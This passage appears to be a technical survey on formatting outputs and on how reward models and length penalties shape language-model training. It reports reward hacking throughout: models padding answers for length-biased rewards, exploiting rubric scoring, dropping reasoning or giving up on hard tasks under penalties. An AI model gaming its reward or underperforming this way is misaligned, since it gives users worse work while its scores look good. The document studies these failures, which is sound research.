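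Nguyen and colleagues also count a correct answer in a broken format as wrong, so constrained decoding raises the score when it prevents a format error. Lee and colleagues accept such answers, so their scores reflect any harm to the reasoning but little of that benefit. Measured accuracy also depends on the rule used to find the final number in an answer. Verma applied three such rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B answers and got accuracies from 55% to 90%.

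A decisive experiment would give the same models hard problems and have them fill in a short form, fill in a long one, and, as a control, give the same information in prose. It would test them with and without constrained decoding, allow plenty of tokens, and report how many answers were correct separately from how many followed the required format. No one seems to have published an experiment that does all of this.

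### Choosing how to produce the format

| Method | Best suited to | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | A few simple fields and tasks the model usually gets right | The lowest, but accuracy may fall on harder tasks |
| Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer | Problems with a definite answer that take several steps | Extra tokens, a longer wait and a higher output limit |
| A second formatting pass | Long writing, or hard problems on a model that loses accuracy in one pass | Two calls, about twice the tokens, and a risk of losing content in the conversion |

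If one pass is enough, it makes sense to put the reasoning field before the answer field and leave out fields that no program will read. *Prove What You Can* (2026) suggests that even a complex form can work this way. Each part of its JSON form began with free-text reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with a simple two-field output. Only 34 of 4,085 answers needed a second request to fix their format. The test had no free-text comparison, so it doesn't rule out that JSON itself lowers accuracy.

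Constrained decoding is worth using when a program would reject an invalid answer. Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they edited files through a coding tool called Pi. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected them and prompted the model to try again. But forcing a model straight into a tool call is risky on a hard problem. When Fan did this to GPT-4o-mini, it gave no reasoning before the call and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

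If the model offers hidden reasoning, turning it on is the simplest remedy, and it can prevent skipped actions as well as wrong answers. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), a model with reasoning off made 51% of the required tool calls when it wrote its decision in JSON and 63% when it answered with a single token. With reasoning on, it made more than 93% of them in both formats.

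Developers who run their own models can separate solving from formatting without a second call. The model can reason freely until it writes an agreed marker, which switches on constrained decoding for the answer. Deng and colleagues instead leave the format out of the prompt. A small helper model estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to a valid result, and the software uses these estimates to adjust the main model's token probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 85% on GSM8K this way, 3 points more than when the prompt asked for the format. But the format was only a fixed closing phrase, so the result is weak evidence about complex JSON. The method also requires access to the main model's token probabilities and about a million sample answers to train the helper.

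The prompt for a second pass should include examples of the finished format, and the output should be checked for dropped items, as with any rewrite. Code often doesn't need a second call to a model. For the file of twelve functions, the model can return each one in a Markdown code block, and a short program can put the code into JSON without changing it.

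## Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers

Training a model on a reward changes its answers to every user, while a prompt changes the style of only one conversation. If the reward favours length, the model learns to pad its answers. If the developer corrects too strongly for this, the model may leave out things users need or get worse in some other way.

### How length gets into the reward

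A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs. Most developers link each answer's score, r, to those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

probability that A beats B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

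The formula doesn't account for why people chose an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used human comparisons from Anthropic, in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model based only on length would fit those choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.32 points higher. Some of these choices reflect better content. But people often struggle to evaluate complex answers and may prefer a long one because it looks thorough, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

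Training can turn a small preference into a large one. The usual method rewards high scores but also charges the model for moving away from its starting version, and a number β (beta) sets the size of that charge. In theory, training ends here:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If β is 0.1 and two answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.32 for the longer one multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by about 25. Real training usually stops well short of this increase, but it also makes the longer answer more likely.

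Repeated rounds of training add to the problem. In online preference training, a model writes answers, a judge picks the better ones, and the model trains on those choices before writing the next batch. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that models trained this way drifted further from the original mix of human preferences with each round. Their method assigns each request a set of preferred features, such as clarity or conciseness, and keeps these features in the same proportions as in the human data. It also reduced length bias, although they had not designed it to.

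In an early study, Singhal and colleagues (2024) showed that training on a reward makes answers longer and that the extra length can raise benchmark scores. They also tried balancing the comparisons by length. Lamparth and colleagues report that on one dataset, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13 but lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. When other researchers later tried balancing the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

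### Why length is partly a fair signal

A reply that converts all twelve functions is longer than one that converts seven, and it deserves a higher score. A correction that removes every link between length and reward would also remove some of the credit for converting the other five.

Lamparth and colleagues say that evidence from several groups supports this. Reward scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and they level off after roughly 100 tokens. When researchers balanced the data or separated length from quality inside the reward model, the failure rate more than doubled on requests where people preferred the longer answer.

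The accuracy of a corrected reward model is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that their correction lowered accuracy on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and raised it where they had chosen the shorter one. They regard the drop as the loss of a shortcut, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs regardless of content. That is a good reason to distrust the original accuracy, but the same drop would also occur if the corrected model had stopped rewarding useful detail. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to check whether the longer answers in those pairs contained more of what the request called for.

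### Ways to correct the reward

#### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty. If its strength, λ, is 4, it subtracts 4 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Suppose the model converts a function correctly and adds a 50-token caveat that the new version handles empty files differently. The answer loses 2 points for the caveat's length, so training favours keeping the caveat only if the reward model gives it more than 2 points.

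Near that threshold, a small difference in reward can greatly change the odds that a model includes a caveat. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 in their experiment. If a caveat worth 1.9 points lowers the overall reward by 0.1, then in theory the odds of including it would fall to less than 1% of what they were, because exp(−0.1 ÷ 0.02) is about 0.007.

The penalty subtracts the same 2 points for 50 tokens of padding as for a useful warning of that length, so the result depends on how well the reward model tells the two apart. The same λ also has a stronger effect with some reward models than with others. If one model's scores are half as spread out as another's, a 4-point penalty is effectively twice as large for the first model.

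#### Removing the part of the score that tracks length

Instead of choosing the penalty by hand, a developer can estimate it. The developer scores a fixed set of answers, fits a straight line to see how much the score rises with length, and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = score − (fitted slope × length)

On those answers, the corrected score no longer rises or falls steadily with length. A more careful version also includes other features in the fit, such as confidence, so that it does not attribute their effects to length.

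ODIN, a method from 2024, builds the separation into the reward model. The model produces two scores, one trained to track length and one trained not to, and the developer discards the length score. A later variant keeps the length score but weights it according to the request, so the answer to a long conversion job could still earn credit for length. In one training run, a judge model preferred the variant's answers in 37% of comparisons and answers trained on the uncorrected reward in 28%. The variant's answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261). This approach most directly accounts for length sometimes being useful, but a single run is little evidence that it works.

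Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They average the reward model's internal state over correct answers to mathematics questions, and separately over wordier versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents wordiness. Before the model scores a new answer, they subtract the part of the model's internal state that lies along that direction.

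#### Fitting a curve

A straight line fits the length bias badly if the bias levels off as answers get longer. Suppose a reward model adds an undeserved 2 points over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 2 points per 100 tokens would subtract 20 points from a 1,000-token answer, even though the bias is only 2 points.

Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the shape of the bias in three stages:

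1. They train an ordinary reward model, bias included.
2. They train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict its reward.
3. They train the reward model again to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the estimate keeps up with the changing reward.

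The fitted curves rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes sloped slightly downward for the longest. In all seven settings that Zhao and colleagues reported, the correction produced shorter answers and a higher length-controlled win rate. But the small network's only input is length, so its output is the same for a complete answer and a padded one of equal length.

#### Length terms without a reward model

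Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. In effect, the model acts as its own reward model:

implied reward = β × log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

Training widens the gap in implied reward between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The implied reward is calculated from the logarithm of probabilities that are products over all the tokens in an answer, so it is a sum with one term per token. Some researchers argue that this makes the method inherently dependent on length.

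Park and colleagues (2024) added a term that subtracts a fixed amount per token. In theory, this produces the same model as a fixed penalty on the implied reward. Answers became shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implied reward on the model's own answers. On a summarising task with β at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called that drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

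Another method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. Its published results do not separate the effect of this length correction from the effects of the method's other changes.

### What a length penalty did to one small model

Lamparth and colleagues used a fixed penalty in the experiment that left a small Llama model more confident but less accurate. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on requests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For each request, the model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, a separate reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained with four random seeds at each setting and tested the resulting 12 models after 600 steps.

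To measure factual accuracy, they asked the model 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, a trivia set, and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
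| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the stronger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and accuracy on open questions was 15 points lower. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

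Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the training pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the wrong answers, and nobody checked whether the model had started to refuse more questions.

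The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between runs. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 29% to 52% with the stronger penalty. With the weaker penalty it is 47% to 57%, which includes the original accuracy.

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the 256-token cap left little room for growth. The weaker penalty returned answers to about their original length with no clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only with the stronger penalty, which made answers much shorter than they were before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against cutting answers below their original length than against undoing the growth from training.

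Other models may react differently. A group that used the same kind of penalty on three larger models reported that the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence. They gave examples but did not measure the effect against a model trained without the penalty.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by two results: whether the trained model's true quality changed, and whether some other bias changed with it.

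| True quality | No other bias changed | Another bias changed |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If a length penalty makes a model drop five of twelve functions and changes nothing else, that is overcorrection. The researchers' own experiment counts as harmful substitution because confidence rose as accuracy fell. If they hadn't measured confidence, the same experiment would have looked like overcorrection.

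Penalising length could also change a bias towards flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore favour telling people they were right. However, this is only a correlation, and the models trained in the penalty experiment did not clearly become more sycophantic.

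#### Why scores on a fixed set of answers cannot separate them

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot always distinguish success from failure, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In simplified form, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose an answer's score is its length plus its confidence plus its quality, all on comparable scales. The correction removes length from the score.
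2. Take a benchmark in which the three features are unrelated. Any result calculated from those answers depends only on the answers and their scores.
3. Use the corrected reward to train four language models that differ only in how the features go together in the answers they write at the start. The benchmark result is the same for all four, because neither the reward model nor the benchmark has changed.
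4. Work out what removing the reward for length does to each one:

change in average quality = −(correlation between length and quality) ÷ β

change in average confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence) ÷ β

The four starting models then produce four different outcomes.

| In the starting model, longer answers are | Quality | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and no more confident | Rises | Unchanged | Success |
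| Worse, and more confident | Rises | Falls | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better, and more confident | Falls slightly | Falls | Harmful substitution |
| Better, and no more confident | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

Taking away the reward for length helps if a model's longer answers are mostly padded, but does harm if they are longer because they are complete.

"Substitution" is an odd word here because the other bias, toward confidence, falls. But if longer answers are less confident at the start, removing the reward for length raises confidence, and the proof works equally well.

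The proof shows only that benchmarks can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning, and at 0.75 with the results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several answers. Benchmarks are useful for ruling out poor reward models, but developers still have to test the trained language model.

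#### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections on five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest.

The first correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to scores and lengths across all requests and subtracts it from the scores. On general requests, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all requests were pooled. But among answers to the same request, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The pooled figure mixes requests that need long answers with requests that don't, whereas in practice a reward model is only used to choose between answers to one request. With one of the five reward models, the correction lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers on mathematics problems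 from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the internal state. It cut the correlation within requests to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. It also raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all the gain came from the oldest and weakest reward model.

The comparison was not entirely neutral. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, and the retest used the other method at a standard strength, although Huang and colleagues had reported better results on one benchmark at a higher strength.

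#### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes only from the retest. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not measure enough other biases to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

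The survey shows that researchers have not tested these methods thoroughly, but most may still work. The standard is also very demanding, because a researcher can always think of another bias to check.

### Newer reward models can undervalue long answers

Before correcting a reward model, a developer should check that it still favours length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with three answers: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a wordy correct one of about 477. A sound reward model should prefer either correct answer to the incorrect one. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy, showing the familiar bias towards length. Several newer ones were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference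 for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, provided the reward in the penalty experiment, but it still scored longer answers somewhat higher on general requests. A single reward model can therefore score long answers too low on one kind of task and too high on another, and a uniform penalty will make one of these errors worse.

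Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. This lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because the models often preferred a wrong answer stated plainly. Reward models may therefore give a caveat a low or negative value even before any length penalty applies.

Removing the direction that matched each bias reduced both the length bias and the bias against hedging. The length correction lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction did not change it. The bias toward agreeing with the user was much harder to correct. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and the correction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm.

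### Rubrics can make answers longer too

Some developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request. A model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

Scoring answers against a list of criteria seems a good way to guard against missing work, because each required item can have its own criterion. But if nearly all the criteria are for things the answer should include, the model can raise its score by adding material, and loses few points for errors or repetition.

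In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Completeness improved, but correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the study, criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. This correlation comes from one training run per setting, so it doesn't prove that the mix of criteria caused the decline.

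The model that checks work against the rubric can also give credit for incomplete work. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judgments of two checkers with those of a panel of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors, the checker credited a criterion when only one of its two requirements was met. In a smaller group, it accepted fewer items than the criterion required, which is like accepting seven converted functions when the criterion is "converts all twelve functions".

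A developer can reduce these errors by giving each function its own criterion and using a stronger checker. Criteria for false statements and unnecessary material would also need enough weight to affect the score. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest this remedy, but they did not test it.

### Testing a correction before relying on it

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward model:

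- Train a language model on the corrected reward, or use the reward to pick the best of many answers, and evaluate the answers that result. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward.
- Measure other biases in those answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling β, so it can change the trained model even if every ranking stays the same.
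- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

Their own training experiment does not meet the fourth condition because it used one small language model, one reward model and one set of requests. It shows that a length penalty can reduce accuracy while scores on a multiple-choice test stay flat, which is enough to justify testing more than one ability. It cannot show how often this happens, or whether larger models would also become overconfident. The advice to evaluate the trained model has stronger support because it also rests on the proof and the retest of published corrections.

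None of the recommended measurements would reveal that an answer had left out five functions. To catch such omissions, a developer should also count the required items in answers from models trained with and without the correction, using both requests that need long answers and requests that need short ones. Comparing several penalty strengths would show whether answers can get shorter before they start to omit required items.

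## Training for shorter answers on tasks with checkable results

When software scores an answer by checking a sum or running a program, length doesn't raise the score, though it may when a learned reward model does the scoring. Developers who train models on these software checks often penalise length anyway, because models rewarded only for being right can learn to write very long reasoning. Since the reward for the work is either pass or fail, developers can calculate when a length penalty will start to favour worse work.

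### Why developers penalise length

Long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) timed a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on competition mathematics. Training with a length limit cut its average time per answer from 93 seconds to 24. Effort settings like the one in Claude Code also save time, but training changes what the model does at any setting.

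Longer outputs also slow training. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent that Microsoft Research trained in five rounds. The agent's reasoning grew longer as training went on, so each further round took more compute, and versions that wrote very long attempts gained less from more training.

Some of the extra text is repetition. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), models often reach a correct answer, derive it again several times and then drift away from it. Cutting that text could make models more accurate and reduce the compute they use.

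Reasoning can also shrink without a length penalty, so a developer whose model stops reasoning after training can't assume that a penalty is the cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers shrank to almost nothing under ordinary training on the outcome. When the researchers used a reward that also gave credit for good reasoning steps and removed its length penalty, answers grew without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

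### Four ways to charge for length

Suppose a model can do a coding task with a full solution that takes 4,000 tokens and passes the tests 90% of the time, or with a shortcut that takes 500 tokens and passes 60% of the time. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, the full solution averages 0.9 and the shortcut 0.6, so training favours the full solution.

#### A penalty on every answer

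reward = pass − λ × (tokens ÷ 1,000)

Here "pass" is 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty per 1,000 tokens. The full solution now has an average reward of 0.9 − 4λ, and the shortcut has 0.6 − 0.5λ. The shortcut has the higher average reward when 3.5λ is greater than 0.3, or λ is above about 0.086.

#### A penalty on successful answers only

reward = pass × (1 − λ × tokens ÷ 1,000)

A failed attempt now scores 0 at any length. The full solution scores 0.9 − 3.6λ on average and the shortcut 0.6 − 0.3λ, so the shortcut scores higher when λ is above about 0.091. This threshold is barely higher than before, because most full solutions succeed and are still penalized for their length.

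#### A free allowance

FrogNano's reward also penalises only successes, and it starts counting after a set number of free tokens, N:

reward for a success = 1 if the attempt uses N tokens or fewer, and 1 − α × ln(tokens ÷ N) if it uses more

With 4,000 free tokens, neither approach is penalized, so the full solution scores higher however large α is. But 1,000 free tokens are too few to ensure this, because the shortcut then scores higher once α is above about 0.24.

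Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of length beyond the allowance adds the same amount, so going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens adds the same penalty as going from 4,000 to 8,000. The count includes everything the agent writes, including reasoning and tool calls, but not tool outputs. A correct solution that hits a limit on time, turns or length scores 0.5.

Liu and colleagues used a blunter version, giving 0 to any answer over a fixed limit. The full solution keeps its 0.9 if the limit is 4,000 tokens, but if the limit is 3,000, it scores 0 and the shortcut always scores higher.

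| Reward | Full solution, λ = 0.05 | Shortcut, λ = 0.05 | Full solution, λ = 0.1 | Shortcut, λ = 0.1 | Shortcut wins when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every answer | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.086 |
| Penalty on successes only | 0.72 | 0.585 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.091 |
| 4,000 free tokens | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | never |

#### A penalty that depends on difficulty

A single allowance cannot suit every task. One fix is to multiply λ by the model's current solve rate, so that tasks it usually fails carry a smaller penalty. In the example, a model that always writes the full solution succeeds on 90% of its attempts. Applying the penalty only to successes raises the threshold from 0.091 to 0.101.

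This scaling also limits how often the model takes shortcuts, because as it takes more of them, its solve rate falls and so does the penalty. With λ at 0.12, the model would in theory settle at about half full solutions and half shortcuts, whereas without the scaling it would take only shortcuts.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewards extra length on questions where longer reasoning has proved more accurate. As written, its formula adds the same bonus to wrong answers, so on those questions a wrong answer of the maximum length would receive the same reward as a very short correct one.

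### Penalising failures rewards giving up

The first two formulas gave almost the same threshold, but they differ greatly on hard tasks. Suppose a full attempt still takes 4,000 tokens and now passes only 10% of the time. The model could also give up after 100 tokens, which never passes. With λ at 0.05, the rewards are:

| | Full attempt | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every answer | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | −0.005 |
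| Penalty on successes only | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |

On the hard task, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying once λ is above about 0.026 if the length penalty applies to every answer, but only above 0.25 if it applies just to successful ones. A λ of 0.05 is therefore safe on the first task under either formula, but on the hard task the first formula teaches the model to stop trying, and it would then lose the occasional successes it could have learned from.

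The common training method makes this worse. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and the software compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ spread of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail and the length penalty applies to every answer, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes the advantages large even when these differences are tiny, so training still strongly favours the shortest failure when λ is smaller. This doesn't happen if all failures earn 0.

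The same thing happens on easy tasks when all eight attempts succeed, even if only successful attempts are penalized for length. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the model Metis-1.6, shows that such a penalty can discourage correct answers even before the model succeeds every time. Correct answers received 1 point if they were no longer than the median correct answer, and 1 − λ if they were longer. With λ at 0.2, and half of the correct answers above the median, the longer ones get a negative advantage once more than about 89% of the model's attempts succeed. Training then makes sound solutions less likely because they show more working. The report proposes setting any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero. The Metis team thought of this fix after training their reasoning model and did not retrain it.

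FrogNano's developers discard groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. They decide this from the test results alone, before adding the length penalty.

Other developers do penalise wrong answers for length. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty starts only near the maximum length, and it is reduced for correct answers to hard problems but not for wrong answers. This shouldn't reward giving up at once, but it does favour stopping before the penalty starts. In *ERR+* (2026), a short wrong answer earns no bonus, and a wrong answer that is longer than average for its group loses points.

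A reward for brevity that applies only to correct answers can still leave a model with low accuracy if it is too large. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning and fewer points for a correct answer with more. The model, which had not yet learned to solve the problems, settled on writing almost no reasoning before giving an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 3%.

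### What happened in training

#### A plain penalty removed the reasoning

The clearest failure comes from a shopping model that predicts what a customer will search for next. It looks at recent clicks and purchases, writes a short piece of reasoning and then gives one search query. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares several rewards from the same starting point:

| Reward | Query quality | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Invalid outputs |
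|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 52 | 8.5% |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 62 | 3.6% |
| Quality minus a plain length penalty | 64.8% | 0 | 10.5% |
| Penalty only on good answers above a fixed length | 74.0% | 42 | 3.0% |
| Full design | 78.6% | 14 | 1.6% |

The report's explanation is that a plain length penalty treats different cases alike. The model may answer briefly because the customer's intention was obvious, or because it guessed a popular search without using the evidence. A long answer may repeat itself or connect purchases from different categories.

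The plain penalty looked successful at first. Partway through training, quality was 72.8%, almost as high as with training on quality alone, and the median reasoning length was only 6 tokens. Then the reasoning disappeared and quality fell. The loss didn't show in the wording of the final queries, which scored 0.81 for expression, against 0.76 without the penalty. But their score for being grounded in the customer's behaviour fell from 0.76 to 0.39.

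The full design gives each request its own length budget, based on the shorter good answers to that request:

reward = quality × exp(−λ × share by which the reasoning exceeds the budget)

The length penalty applies only to answers that pass a quality threshold, and answers shorter than the budget get no extra reward. Multiplying the quality score by the penalty prevents a short, poor answer from making up for its quality with a bonus for brevity. Another rule drops the penalty for a group of answers if the penalty would rank a clearly worse answer above a better one.

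Restricting the penalty to good answers above a fixed length restored 9.2 points of quality, which is strong evidence that the plain penalty had caused the loss. The later gains are harder to interpret because quality here is not a simple pass or fail, and the same judge model helped score the answers in both training and the final test. Some of the rise to 78.6% may come from the model learning to write answers that this judge scores highly.

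#### Easy problems lost more than hard ones

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, studied the success-only penalty on mathematics and blame its failures on two faults.

They call the first a diluted baseline. Before GRPO divides by the spread, the advantage of a correct answer is:

(1 − p) − λ × (its length − p × average length of correct answers)

Here p is the share of attempts that passed, and lengths are in thousands of tokens. The formula counts failed attempts as having zero length, so if two of eight attempts passed and both took 4,000 tokens, it compares each with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. With λ at 0.05, each correct answer's advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.60, even though both are the same length.

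The algebra is right, but when the correct answers are equally long, dividing by the spread cancels the penalty's effect, because the penalty shrinks the advantage and the spread by the same proportion. Dilution should therefore do less harm under GRPO than the argument implies.

The second fault is that a fixed penalty ignores difficulty. Peng and colleagues expected it to cut necessary reasoning on hard problems and be too weak on easy ones. Their method compares each correct answer only with other correct answers and multiplies the length term by the pass rate. They tested it on two small models. The table shows accuracy and average length for the first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

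| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens | 68.1%, 6,061 tokens |
| Plain penalty | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens | 64.6%, 4,747 tokens |
| Adjusted penalty | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens | 68.5%, 4,908 tokens |

The adjusted penalty saved nearly as many tokens as the plain one without lowering average accuracy. On the second model, accuracy was 72.5% with no penalty, 68.3% with the plain one and 72.2% with the adjusted one.

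But the plain penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest test, where it cut answer length by 78% and accuracy by 9 points. On the hardest test, it cut length by 9% and accuracy by less than 2 points. Peng and colleagues predicted the opposite. The result fits the arithmetic of GRPO better, since most attempts at easy problems pass and length is the main remaining difference between them.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because the plain-penalty model used GRPO and the other two used a related method that doesn't divide by the spread. The AIME test also has only 30 problems, so the adjusted penalty's 1.5-point lead over no penalty equals about half a problem.

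Setting a separate length limit for each problem doesn't always help. *The Halt Vector* (2026) calculates from stored answers that a single limit would give no useful signal on about 52% of problems, compared with about 1% for separate limits. In actual training, however, a plain length penalty beat every version with separate limits. The plain penalty shortened answers by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

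#### A hard limit worked after changes to the training

Liu and colleagues argue that the training method matters more than the form of the penalty. They gave 0 to every answer above 4,000 tokens and found that this simple rule went wrong in two ways:

- **Too little reward early on.** For nearly half of the problems, all 16 attempts scored 0, mostly because they were too long. The model learned nothing from those problems and practised mainly on ones it could already solve briefly.
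- **Answers that became too short.** Later, all 16 attempts passed on about 40% of the problems. These were easy ones with short answers, and in one run the model settled at around 2,000 tokens, half of what the limit allowed.

To fix both, they discarded problems on which all the attempts scored the same and drew new ones. Answers then shortened quickly, and grew again towards the limit as harder problems came in. Liu and colleagues also measured the spread of rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group. They made it easier for training to reinforce rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

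With all these changes, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average answer fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Its accuracy rose on all five mathematics tests, from an average of 68.0% to 69.7%. A smaller model also improved. These results compare each model before and after the training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at mathematics. That practice could also be hiding a loss of accuracy caused by the limit.

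A stronger model with 8 billion parameters did less well. Its average answer shrank from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, about one problem out of 30. Liu and colleagues suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by taking the largest quarter of the changes that training made to the model's weights and adding them to the original model at 70% strength. The merged model scored 66.7% and averaged 3,237 tokens.

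When Liu and colleagues tried other penalties with the same training method, each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none was better on both. This doesn't mean that every penalty is safe. A hard limit doesn't penalize length below the limit, so a 3,900-token solution gets the same reward as a 500-token one, whereas the penalty that failed in the shopping model applied to every token.

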